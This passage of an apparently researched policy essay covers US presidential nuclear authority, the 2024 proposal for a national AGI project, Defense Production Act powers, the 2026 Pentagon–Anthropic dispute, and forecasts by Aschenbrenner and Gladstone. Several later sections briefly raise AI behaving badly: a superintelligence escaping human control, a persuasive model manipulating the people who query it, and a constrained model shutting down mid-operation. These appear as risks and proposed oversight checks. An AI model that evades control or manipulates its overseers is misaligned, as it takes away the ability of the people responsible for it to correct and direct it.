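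Symington then compared the bomb to goods that improve once salesmen hear customers' complaints. Truman replied that "this isn't a military weapon", and that it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. Royall complained that spending 98 percent of the atomic energy money on weapons made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused Forrestal's request.

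In September, the National Security Council answered Royall's question about authority in a paper known as NSC-30, which concluded that "the Chief Executive" would decide on the use of atomic weapons in war. The council recommended against deciding in advance whether or when to use them, and it opposed raising the matter in public. It argued that debate might encourage the Soviets to doubt American resolve, and that if the American people were to decide, they should do so in an actual emergency. A surprise attack would have left them little time to decide. Truman approved the paper tacitly. Because it was top secret, the public had no part in adopting the policy.

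In November 1950, Truman's remarks about using the bomb in Korea caused alarm. The White House then announced that "by law" only the president could authorize an atomic attack, although no statute contained such a rule.

Civilian custody began to give way during the Korean War. In 1951 Truman let the military hold nine complete weapons, which it moved to Guam. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, summarizes Wellerstein's explanation that Truman was about to dismiss the popular General Douglas MacArthur and wanted to show support for the armed forces. Because this bargain was unspoken, the explanation depends on inference. In September 1952 Truman approved a procedure under which the president would authorize the secretary of defense to use atomic weapons. The same document gave the military custody of weapons overseas and of as many at home as readiness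 required.

President Dwight Eisenhower transferred most of the weapons from the AEC to the military. The AEC had been able to store a bomb's nuclear core separately, but newer designs sealed the core inside the weapon, and planners now expected to need weapons within minutes. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the military held about 90 percent of more than 18,000 weapons. He had also given some commanders permission in advance to use them in certain emergencies, a practice called predelegation. Those officers would still legally have been acting on the president's authority, but the practice loosened the personal control that Truman had wanted. Later presidents tightened it again.

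### Sole authority today and the bills to limit it

The president can still order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. An aide carries the communications equipment, known as the football, and the president carries a card with identification codes. The president may consult advisers, and officers might refuse an order they consider illegal, but nobody has a formal veto. The secretary of defense does not have to agree, though many people believe otherwise. Gibbons notes that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide, and that most Americans say in polls that they are uncomfortable with sole authority.

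In January 2025, Senator Edward Markey and six colleagues introduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act. It would bar federal spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The bill counts a strike as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that there has been a nuclear attack on the United States, its territories or certain allies. The president would keep sole authority to retaliate. The president also appoints and can dismiss the two officials who would confirm an attack. PolicySoup's *H.R. 669 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the House version still in committee in July 2026.

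In May 2026, Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war with Iran had raised the risk of an unwise nuclear decision by the president. In October, the disarmament campaign Back from the Brink circulated a statement to Congress about what it called President Donald Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons after the midterm elections. Common Dreams reported in *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026) that more than 200 groups had appealed to Congress to prevent such an attack.

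Congress has had trouble restraining even the conventional war with Iran. In June both chambers voted to direct the president to withdraw American forces from it, which they had not done to any president since the War Powers Act of 1973, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). The resolution passed 215–208 in the House and 50–48 in the Senate, but it lacked the force of law and the war continued, according to *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026). In November the Senate rejected another attempt to limit strikes on Iran, according to *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* (CBS News, 2026).

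### Did the bomb create the imperial presidency?

The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who had worked in Kennedy's White House, popularized the phrase with *The Imperial Presidency* in 1973. He argued that presidents had taken over the power to make war, which the Constitution gives to Congress. In his account, Truman took a decisive step in 1950 when he sent troops to Korea without asking Congress. Schlesinger gave the bomb a part in this shift but put more weight on a long series of wars and foreign crises.

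In *Bomb Power* (2010), Garry Wills argues that the national security state, the permanent military and intelligence apparatus of the Cold War, grew up largely around the bomb. He sees the Manhattan Project, with its hidden funding and its officials who answered to the president, as the model for later secret government. In his account, presidents needed wartime powers all the time because they might have to order a nuclear attack at any moment, so those powers no longer lapsed when a war ended.

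Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of literature, went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), arguing that nuclear weapons are incompatible with constitutional government. A president who wanted a conventional war had to persuade Congress to declare it and large numbers of citizens to fight it. With nuclear weapons, a handful of people can kill millions without the consent of Congress or the public.

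One reply is that executive power had grown in earlier wars. In 1861, before Congress met, Abraham Lincoln called up troops, blockaded Southern ports and suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court. Woodrow Wilson's administration jailed critics of the First World War. Roosevelt ordered the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942, when the bomb was still a research project. He could build the bomb in secret because he already had a wartime president's powers and budgets.

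Wills could answer that those earlier powers receded in peacetime and that the bomb made them permanent. The timing supports him only partly. The National Security Act of 1947, which created the National Security Council and the Central Intelligence Agency, owed much to the failure to foresee Pearl Harbor and to quarrels among the armed services. The United States also demobilized quickly after 1945, when it was the only country with the bomb. Military spending rose sharply only after the Korean War began.

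Wellerstein argues that Truman took control of atomic bombs to restrain the military. Truman "wanted the power to make sure they were not used again", he writes in a passage that Lauder quotes in *The Burden of the Bomb*. Lilienthal's account of the 1948 custody meeting is good evidence for this, although Lilienthal was arguing for one side. But Truman also approved the hydrogen bomb and a much larger arsenal. Ross admires Wellerstein's book but thinks it should have traced Truman's influence on later presidents more explicitly.

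Truman's motives explain why the system began, but his successors inherited his authority without necessarily sharing those motives. His reasons therefore do not make it any harder for a later president to order an attack. Wellerstein himself concludes that Truman put the person of the president at the center of the nuclear age, so he agrees with Wills about much of the result.

The record supports the critics best on the use of the bomb. Scarry is right that a president can start a nuclear war without the consent of Congress, whatever the Constitution requires. Wills is right that secrecy helped keep this arrangement out of public debate. Their case is weaker on the building of the bomb, because Congress created the AEC, paid for it and supervised it through a powerful committee, even if that committee often wanted more weapons. The broader claim that the bomb created the imperial presidency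 is also overstated. Schlesinger's emphasis on war in general fits better with Congress's failure to stop the conventional war in Iran.

The weapon itself also did not require one person to be in charge. The President and the Bomb contrasts the American system with the Soviet one, in which authority came from a committee, the Politburo. American presidents established sole authority by directive, so a president could require a second official's consent in the same way, but the next president could drop the requirement. A statute would be harder to undo, though passing one would require either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

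## What did the 2024 commission ask Congress for, and which powers would that use?

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to create a national AGI project, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted five months earlier in a widely read essay. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to report on the security consequences of trade with China. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members, and Congress is free to ignore their advice. The AGI proposal came first among the 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, though that vote covered the whole document.

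### The request

The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under their proposal, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, along with funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" the top priority rating, DX.

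Agencies usually depend on money that Congress appropriates one year at a time. A company that built a data center for the government on those terms would depend on the next Congress continuing to fund it. A multiyear contract commits the government for longer and can entitle the company to compensation if officials cancel it. That would attract companies, but it would also weaken the annual appropriations vote, which gave Representative Engel his leverage over the War Department in 1945.

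The proposed contracts suggest that private labs would do most of the work, as DuPont did at Hanford, but the commissioners did not say who would have Groves's job of directing the program, what would be secret or which committees would oversee it. They mentioned the secretary of defense only as the official who would issue the ratings. They were much more specific about export controls in the same report, where they proposed a coordinating task force under the national security advisor with its own budget and staff. They also wanted the Commerce Department to tell congressional committees about certain export licenses within 30 days of granting them.

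The goal is also unclear, because a program director could not tell from the commission's definition of AGI when to stop. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first phrase describes AGI as most people use the term, but the second is closer to superintelligence.

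### Was China racing to build AGI?

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defense contracts, and became an under secretary of state in 2025. Explaining the proposal to Reuters, he argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Martina and Tong, 2024). He added that "China is racing towards AGI". In ThePrint's version of the story, he also described energy infrastructure as a significant bottleneck.

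Critics objected that the commission had produced almost no evidence of a race to AGI, and they were right about its report. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that discusses AI, mentions AGI only in the recommendation. The rest of its AI discussion describes a broad Chinese industrial and military effort that isn't specific to AGI. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and one estimate put its state-led investment in chips since 2014 at more than $150 billion. In a sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI directly, most often for autonomous vehicles. The commission judged that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, and it cited the chairman of Alibaba, who thought Chinese firms were at least two years behind.

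The chapter also makes basic errors, such as describing OpenAI as a model, but these errors don't mean the commissioners are wrong about the importance of AGI. The missing evidence is more serious because the commissioners justified the whole program as a race.

Later accounts of Beijing's intentions mostly contradict Helberg. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper by a member of the commission's own staff, explains that China's term "general AI" refers to broadly capable systems. Chinese officials want these systems more for goals such as manufacturing productivity than for rivaling human cognition. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal.

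The conduct of Chinese companies gives Helberg's view more support. DeepSeek and Alibaba have named AGI as a goal, and DeepSeek's R1 model showed in January 2025 that Chinese labs could approach the frontier despite American controls on chips. Luong leaves open whether China chose its strategy or adapted to a shortage of computing power. If it adapted, Beijing might change course once it had more chips. Helberg's argument about first movers also holds whether or not a race has begun, but it shows only that an American lead is valuable, and the commission thought the country already had one. An American crash program could also persuade Beijing to start the race Helberg described.

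### How a DX rating works

Under the Commerce Department's rules for the Defense Production Act, a rated order is either DO or DX. Suppliers must put DX orders before DO orders, and both before unrated ones. The Pentagon keeps DX for a small number of urgent programs. In 2007, for example, it gave the rating to the heavily armored trucks it was rushing to Iraq to protect against roadside bombs.

Suppose a chip company expects to finish 100,000 AI chips in March and has promised them all to a cloud provider. A contractor for the national project then places a DX order for 40,000, for delivery that month. If the chip company normally sells such chips, it generally has to accept the order and ship those 40,000 first. The cloud provider gets 60,000 in March and waits for the rest. It cannot collect damages for the delay, because the Act protects companies that break a contract to comply with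 a rated order. The chip company must also put the DX rating on its orders for the memory and other parts it needs, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

This would work less well for AI than for trucks. According to the commission, one company in Taiwan made nearly all the advanced chips that American firms designed, and an American rating does not bind a factory in Taiwan. A rating also helps only while most orders lack it. If every chip, generator and transformer for AI were rated DX, suppliers would have to rank those orders by delivery date, and a missile program's DX order could wait behind a data center's.

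### What the Act could make a lab do

A national AGI project would need researchers and models as well as chips. The Act covers services, so the president could place a rated order for access to a frontier model. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, which could include most AI chips. To control the ordinary civilian market in this way, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market.

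Other parts of the Act could make cooperation attractive. The government can offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production. It can also approve agreements among competitors and give them a defense against antitrust claims, which frontier labs would want before pooling their chips and staff. The Act also lets officials demand information, and the Biden administration used it to make AI companies report safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025.

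The Act's powers fall well short of nationalization. It originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists setting wage ceilings and settling labor disputes among the other expired powers. The power to compel contracts does not cover employment contracts, so researchers who objected to working for the government could quit. A lab that lost most of its researchers might be of little use to a national project, even if it still had its chips.

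It is harder to say whether the government could make a lab change its model. The rules let a supplier reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that a model retrained without safeguards would be a new product, and that the lab's limits on use are part of its regular terms of sale. The government could answer that a model with fewer restrictions is still the same product, and that Congress wrote the Act to override sellers' preferences. A dispute in 2026 nearly brought this question to court.

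### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from a later court opinion. According to Grantham-Philips, Anthropic was also the last of its peers not to supply its technology to a new internal military network.

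Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it tailor its model to military needs (Axios, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). A senior Pentagon official told reporters that the Act would compel Anthropic to let the military use its tools "if they want to or not" (Michigan Public, 2026). The two threats were hard to reconcile, since they implied that Claude was both too risky for military systems and too important to do without.

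Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress did not intend the Act to give officials "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). She and Senator Andy Kim warned that using the Act this way would destroy bipartisan support for a strong law.

Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth then chose to exclude the company, formally declaring Claude a significant supply chain risk on March 3. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The lawsuits that followed have therefore tested the government's power to exclude a lab, but have not settled whether it can force one to cooperate.

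Hegseth had relied on two laws to make the designations, and the courts have ruled differently on each. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Reuters reported that she also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

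Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (summarized in Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse predicted in November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

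Anthropic says exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, so exclusion can put heavy pressure on a lab even when it has many private customers. A lab inside a national AGI project might have no customer but the government, and its managers would find it much harder to insist on limits like those Anthropic defended.

### Youngstown and the power over money

A president might try to take over the labs without relying on the Defense Production Act. The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. The power to requisition property still existed,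 but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it.

Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorization and the least when acting against its will. If Congress has been silent, the president's power is uncertain. A DX rating for an AI program would have Congress's authorization as long as the Act was in force. An order merging OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under a federal director would probably lack that authorization, and a court might count the expiry of the requisition power against the order.

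The government could still turn to a little-used section of the 1948 draft law, which lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses an order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. That condition fits artillery shells much better than a general-purpose AI model, which also has civilian uses.

Litigation might also come too late. The Supreme Court needed just under eight weeks to decide *Youngstown*, and the owners got their mills back. If officials copied a lab's model weights while a similar case was pending, a judge could order them to delete the copies, but the lab would have to trust the government's count of them.

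Congress can also refuse to fund the project. The Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation, and a DX rating does not provide money to pay suppliers. This is a substantial check on a publicly funded project, though most members of Congress did not know they were voting to fund the bomb in 1944. It is a weaker check on AI, because private companies already pay for most of the work. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google would spend more than $400 billion in 2026, largely on data centers. An administration that could direct those companies through contract terms and priority ratings might need relatively little from Congress.

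The project would still need the Defense Production Act, most of which expires unless Congress renews it. The Act lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, but existing ones remain in force. Congress then extended the Act to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

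A bill introduced in 2026, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Draft text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would stop the president from controlling the civilian distribution of any material for more than a year. The president could extend that period by up to 180 days, only after reporting to Congress that the extension was essential to national defense. Such a limit would make it harder to keep chips from rival labs for as long as a national project might take.

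### What Congress has done

As of December 2026, Congress had not created the program that the commission recommended. The defense authorization act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, which is a far smaller step. The main AI bills now pending would regulate frontier labs. The president created the Genesis Mission, the closest thing to the commission's proposal, by executive order, so Congress has yet to vote on who should direct a national AGI project.

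## Who would be in charge under the essays that foresee a government AGI project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. He wrote a memo criticizing the company's security, and OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay whose fourth part, *The Project*, forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In April 2025 Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a small firm that had earlier assessed AI risks for the State Department, published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), in which they tried to work out how such a project could run and how it might fail.

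### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner expected the government to start taking AGI seriously as suddenly as it had Covid. In late February 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. With AI, he thought the trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as a model helping novices make bioweapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the labs. By about 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington would be asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He expected the project to be underway by 2028 and superintelligence to follow by 2030.

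Aschenbrenner thought the government might nationalize the labs, but not necessarily. He predicted that the Defense Department would deal with them much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that also included the big cloud companies. He expected the labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. In a footnote, he conceded that this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. Companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

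A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, a facility built for handling secret intelligence. They would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". The Defense Production Act could not limit their freedom to leave, since it does not cover employment contracts. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes the project necessary, because a private company probably could not protect its model weights from a determined Chinese effort to steal them.

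### The "sane chain of command"

Aschenbrenner's other main argument is that private firms should not command a superintelligence. He warns that a chief executive who controlled one might be able to overthrow the government without the cooperation of the lab's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. He compares this to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that society has already decided that democratic governments should control the military, so leaving such a weapon with private firms would be the radical choice.

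He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who defended inherited institutions against revolution. He argues that courts, constitutional checks and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries, while the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and about 700 employees threatened to resign. The board reinstated Altman within five days, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions.

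The nuclear comparison supports Aschenbrenner's case less than he suggests. American institutions have kept the arsenal under civilian control by giving the president sole authority to order its use. An AGI project with the same chain of command would be safe from a reckless CEO, but it would depend on the judgment of one elected official. Aschenbrenner seems to accept that risk, since he writes that the country will need the government "regardless of the Administration".

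In another footnote, he does propose one specific check, Senate confirmation of key officials. He writes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and that the country probably should not repeat this. He is partly wrong about the history, since Vice President Wallace and a few congressional leaders did know. But confirmation would be a change from the wartime arrangement, in which the Army chose Groves to run the project and the Senate had no vote on the choice. Senators could question a nominee in public and refuse to confirm one they distrusted. They would have less influence once the official took office and answered to the president.

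*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also questions his use of Burke, who thought that radical changes to institutions tend to cause unintended damage. Moving the country's best AI researchers into a secure facility under an accelerated executive command would be such a change. A Burkean might prefer stronger governance within the labs, slower state involvement and several competing firms. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that the technology will cause an upheaval anyway, and that the old institutions could survive it only by taking control of the technology. He returned to this theme in November 2026, when he said that AI could bring the kind of upheaval Burke warned about (Lutz, 2026, *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*).

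### Forecast and recommendation

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive and that the project will happen whether people like it or not, but much of the chapter is advocacy. He calls the project the only sane option and would rather it began early than late. He wants an alliance of democracies like the one Roosevelt and Churchill formed in the Quebec Agreement, partly because allies would provide "helpful checks and balances". He would also offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

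Either of these claims could be true without the other. The government might never start a project, even if starting one would be wise, or it might start one and run it badly. Aschenbrenner recognizes the second possibility, writing that the project is inevitable but not certain to be good.

He also lists questions he has not answered: how the government would organize the project, whether it would be competent, how the checks and balances would work, and what a sane chain of command would look like. He complained that almost nobody had thought about them. In his example, safety tests on a new model come back ambiguous just as intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead, and somebody has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He does not say who would make that decision or who could overrule it.

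### What Gladstone found

Harris and Harris spent 12 months interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers and data center builders. In November 2024 they toured an AI data center with former special forces operators, who looked for ways to attack it. Most of their sources are anonymous, and they redacted many technical details, so outsiders cannot check much of what they found. One former OpenAI researcher told them that the board's function was to pretend to oversee the company, but some current employees did not share that view.

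According to Harris and Harris, one operator thought an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data center worth about $2 billion. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together could have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, and said they went unfixed for months. A former defense official believed that China had almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs. Researchers also said that an expert could pass on some of the most valuable training secrets in a ten-minute conversation, which protecting the weights would not prevent.

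Harris and Harris concluded that the project would need new data centers, preferably in remote areas, because existing ones probably could not be made secure enough. It would also need faster and more thorough background checks, and labs would need legal protection to dismiss people who failed. These checks could exclude many researchers. One senior researcher said that well over half of those at frontier labs were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris acknowledge that strict vetting would slow the work and face constitutional obstacles.

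### Gladstone's proposals for control

Harris and Harris concluded that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they consulted, including people inside the government, doubted that officials could run such a project day to day. The labs would build the models, while the department would supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the integrity of the chain of command. Investors would earn returns from whatever the project could safely sell, and the government would pay for the security and oversight that investors had no reason to fund.

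The most concrete proposals address how a department that did not direct the research would get good information about it. Harris and Harris heard from dozens of people that some labs use their policy teams to filter what officials learn. They want the oversight team to talk to researchers directly and constantly, and researchers to have whistleblower protections and a duty to report problems. This is nearly the opposite of Groves's system, in which Szilard's petition to Truman had to go through Groves himself.

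They also want checks in place before anyone needs them. Otherwise, they warn, a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They say the project should be able to halt after a serious security breach, or if evidence suggested that people could not control the next system. Once a model became persuasive enough, no team member should be able to query it alone. They suggest letting a few people make some urgent decisions without waiting for approval, as nuclear commanders can when a president has delegated authority to them, though this would weaken their superiors' control.

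Some of their other ideas would weaken outside scrutiny. They recommend "no-year" funding, which an agency can keep spending after the fiscal year ends, and they admit that Congress gives up some power by granting it. They also favor remote sites, partly because public records requests could expose sensitive details about a project elsewhere. They do not reconcile these ideas with their call for the government to commit to as much transparency and oversight as it can, which they argue would win over allies.

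| | Wartime bomb project | Aschenbrenner | Harris and Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the work | Groves, with contractors | Merged labs; director not named | Labs, in partnership with the government |
| Supervising department | War Department | Defense, most likely | Energy, most likely |
| Role of Congress | Voted funds, mostly without knowing why | Votes trillions; Senate confirms key officials | Votes money that does not expire |
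| Who could stop it | Mainly the president | Not stated | Checks must allow a halt; nobody named to order it |

Harris and Harris leave open how many people should have to approve a major decision and which decisions count as major. They also ask how to remove a compromised leader without creating a procedure an adversary could capture. Both plans keep much of the wartime security but do not put a general in charge, and neither specifies who would lead instead.

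### Is a takeover inevitable?

Governments have rarely nationalized a technology just because their armed forces needed it. Modern armies depend on steel, electricity and computers, but governments mostly buy these from private firms and keep the last, secret steps of weapons design to themselves. Nuclear weapons are unusual. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that they require uranium-235 or plutonium, which states could control, whereas anyone who steals model weights can copy them without limit.

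The dispute therefore depends partly on how close a frontier model is to being a weapon by itself. If it is a general input like electricity, which becomes a weapon only when combined with other tools and secret plans, officials can guard the plans and buy the rest. The government has a much stronger reason to take custody of the weights if they are close to a usable weapon on their own. Aschenbrenner puts AGI in a category "more like nukes than the internet". That was debatable for the models of 2024, which needed a lot of extra software to do useful work, but a superintelligence would presumably need much less help.

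People with very different politics share his premise. Ackerman, who wants to nationalize the AI companies, also calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and says oligarchs should not own it. In his essay for the R Street Institute, Thierer replies that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control, always on the grounds that the technology is too powerful to leave alone. This is a fair reason to doubt that a takeover must happen, but it does not show that the calls are wrong this time.

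Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected early on that AGI by 2027 depended on several leaps of faith, including the idea that language models could reason. He also worried that leaders who believed in such a deadline could use it to justify almost anything, from nationalizing labs to shutting out foreign researchers. Later progress has weakened his technical doubts. On one test of graduate-level science, the best model's score rose from 60% when Aschenbrenner was writing to 94% by May 2026. In November 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' view that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. The political worry remains, because even a correct deadline gives officials a reason to skip hearings and approvals.

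Aschenbrenner may also have made his forecast more likely to come true. Harris and Harris credit him with bringing nationalization into the mainstream national security debate, and the USCC made its recommendation later the same year.

### Would rivals let the project finish?

Groves could hide the purpose of Oak Ridge, but everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much energy to conceal. Splitting it among several campuses would leave the connections between them open to attack. Harris and Harris therefore assume that China would know about the project from the start, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort.

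In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use a similar assumption to argue against racing at all. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and both governments know it, each has a strong reason to attack before the other finishes. The belief that justifies the race therefore also makes war more likely. They add that a race raises the risk of losing control of the AI and that winning it could endanger democracy at home. In their view, the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. If so, a reliable way to verify restraint could prevent the race.

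In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect states to sabotage a rival that is nearing AI dominance. A state could start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, strike the rival's data centers. They think this threat could deter both sides from seeking dominance, a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction. China would then have a practical veto over an American project, though not a formal one like Britain's under the Quebec Agreement.

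The veto might not be reliable. A government has to notice a rival's progress in time, and better algorithms are harder to see than a new data center. Harris and Harris, crediting Hendrycks, also note that bombing a data center may stop further training but does not destroy a model whose weights are stored safely elsewhere.

Their main reply is that private labs are in the same danger. They expect that if an American company neared superintelligence without government protection, China would steal its model, sabotage its training and finish the work. They found no national security professional who took seriously the idea of cooperating with China or Russia on this, and they think the technology to verify an agreement is years away.

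This is a good answer to anyone who thinks leaving AI to the companies would avoid a confrontation, but it is less persuasive on whether a declared national project would make the confrontation worse. Harris and Harris think China could hardly be pushing harder already. Their main evidence is an announced investment of 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) in AI infrastructure, but China could want that infrastructure for ordinary commercial AI. Luong and Chan found little sign that Chinese policymakers were aiming for AGI.

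### Private money

Building the bomb in 1942 required government money. Stine puts the cost of the wartime project at $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or roughly $35 billion today. Harris and Harris cite an expectation that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That is more than eight times the cost of the bomb project.

*The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) quotes a press report on a still larger, longer-range estimate by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh, who projects $10.3 trillion of investment in data centers and related AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032. At that rate, investors would spend the cost of the Manhattan Project about every ten days. The spending would average 3.6% of GDP a year, compared with 0.4% for the bomb in its peak year. The gap is very large, even though the projection overstates the cost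 of developing AGI because much of the money would go to running AI services for customers.

The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks this difference undermines the whole analogy. He argued this in a *Financial Times* column on October 2, 2026, and discussed it the next day in *Against historic normalization*. He argues that the bomb came from state industrial policy, while AI came from private companies that first paid for it with their own cash and then turned to Wall Street. In the full column, which the newspaper *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, he writes that the main actors are now businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks, people immediately suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their market position.

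Private wealth changes how the government could exercise control over AI, though it leaves intact Aschenbrenner's case for that control, which rests on security and command. Roosevelt could have ended the bomb project by cutting off its funds, and DuPont, working for a fee of one dollar, would have lost little. Tooze cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Stopping AI development now might well cause one. Harris and Harris would give investors a share of the project's profits to keep them investing, so a director who halted the project for safety reasons would face pressure from shareholders as well as from generals worried about China.

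### The forecast in December 2026

Aschenbrenner has predicted AI much better than he has predicted the government. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* profile in which Stephen Witt credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the defense budget and that AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. Witt also says that Chinese spies have targeted AI companies, as Aschenbrenner predicted. But Aschenbrenner expected the discovery of Chinese infiltration to help trigger a government project, and so far no such project has followed.

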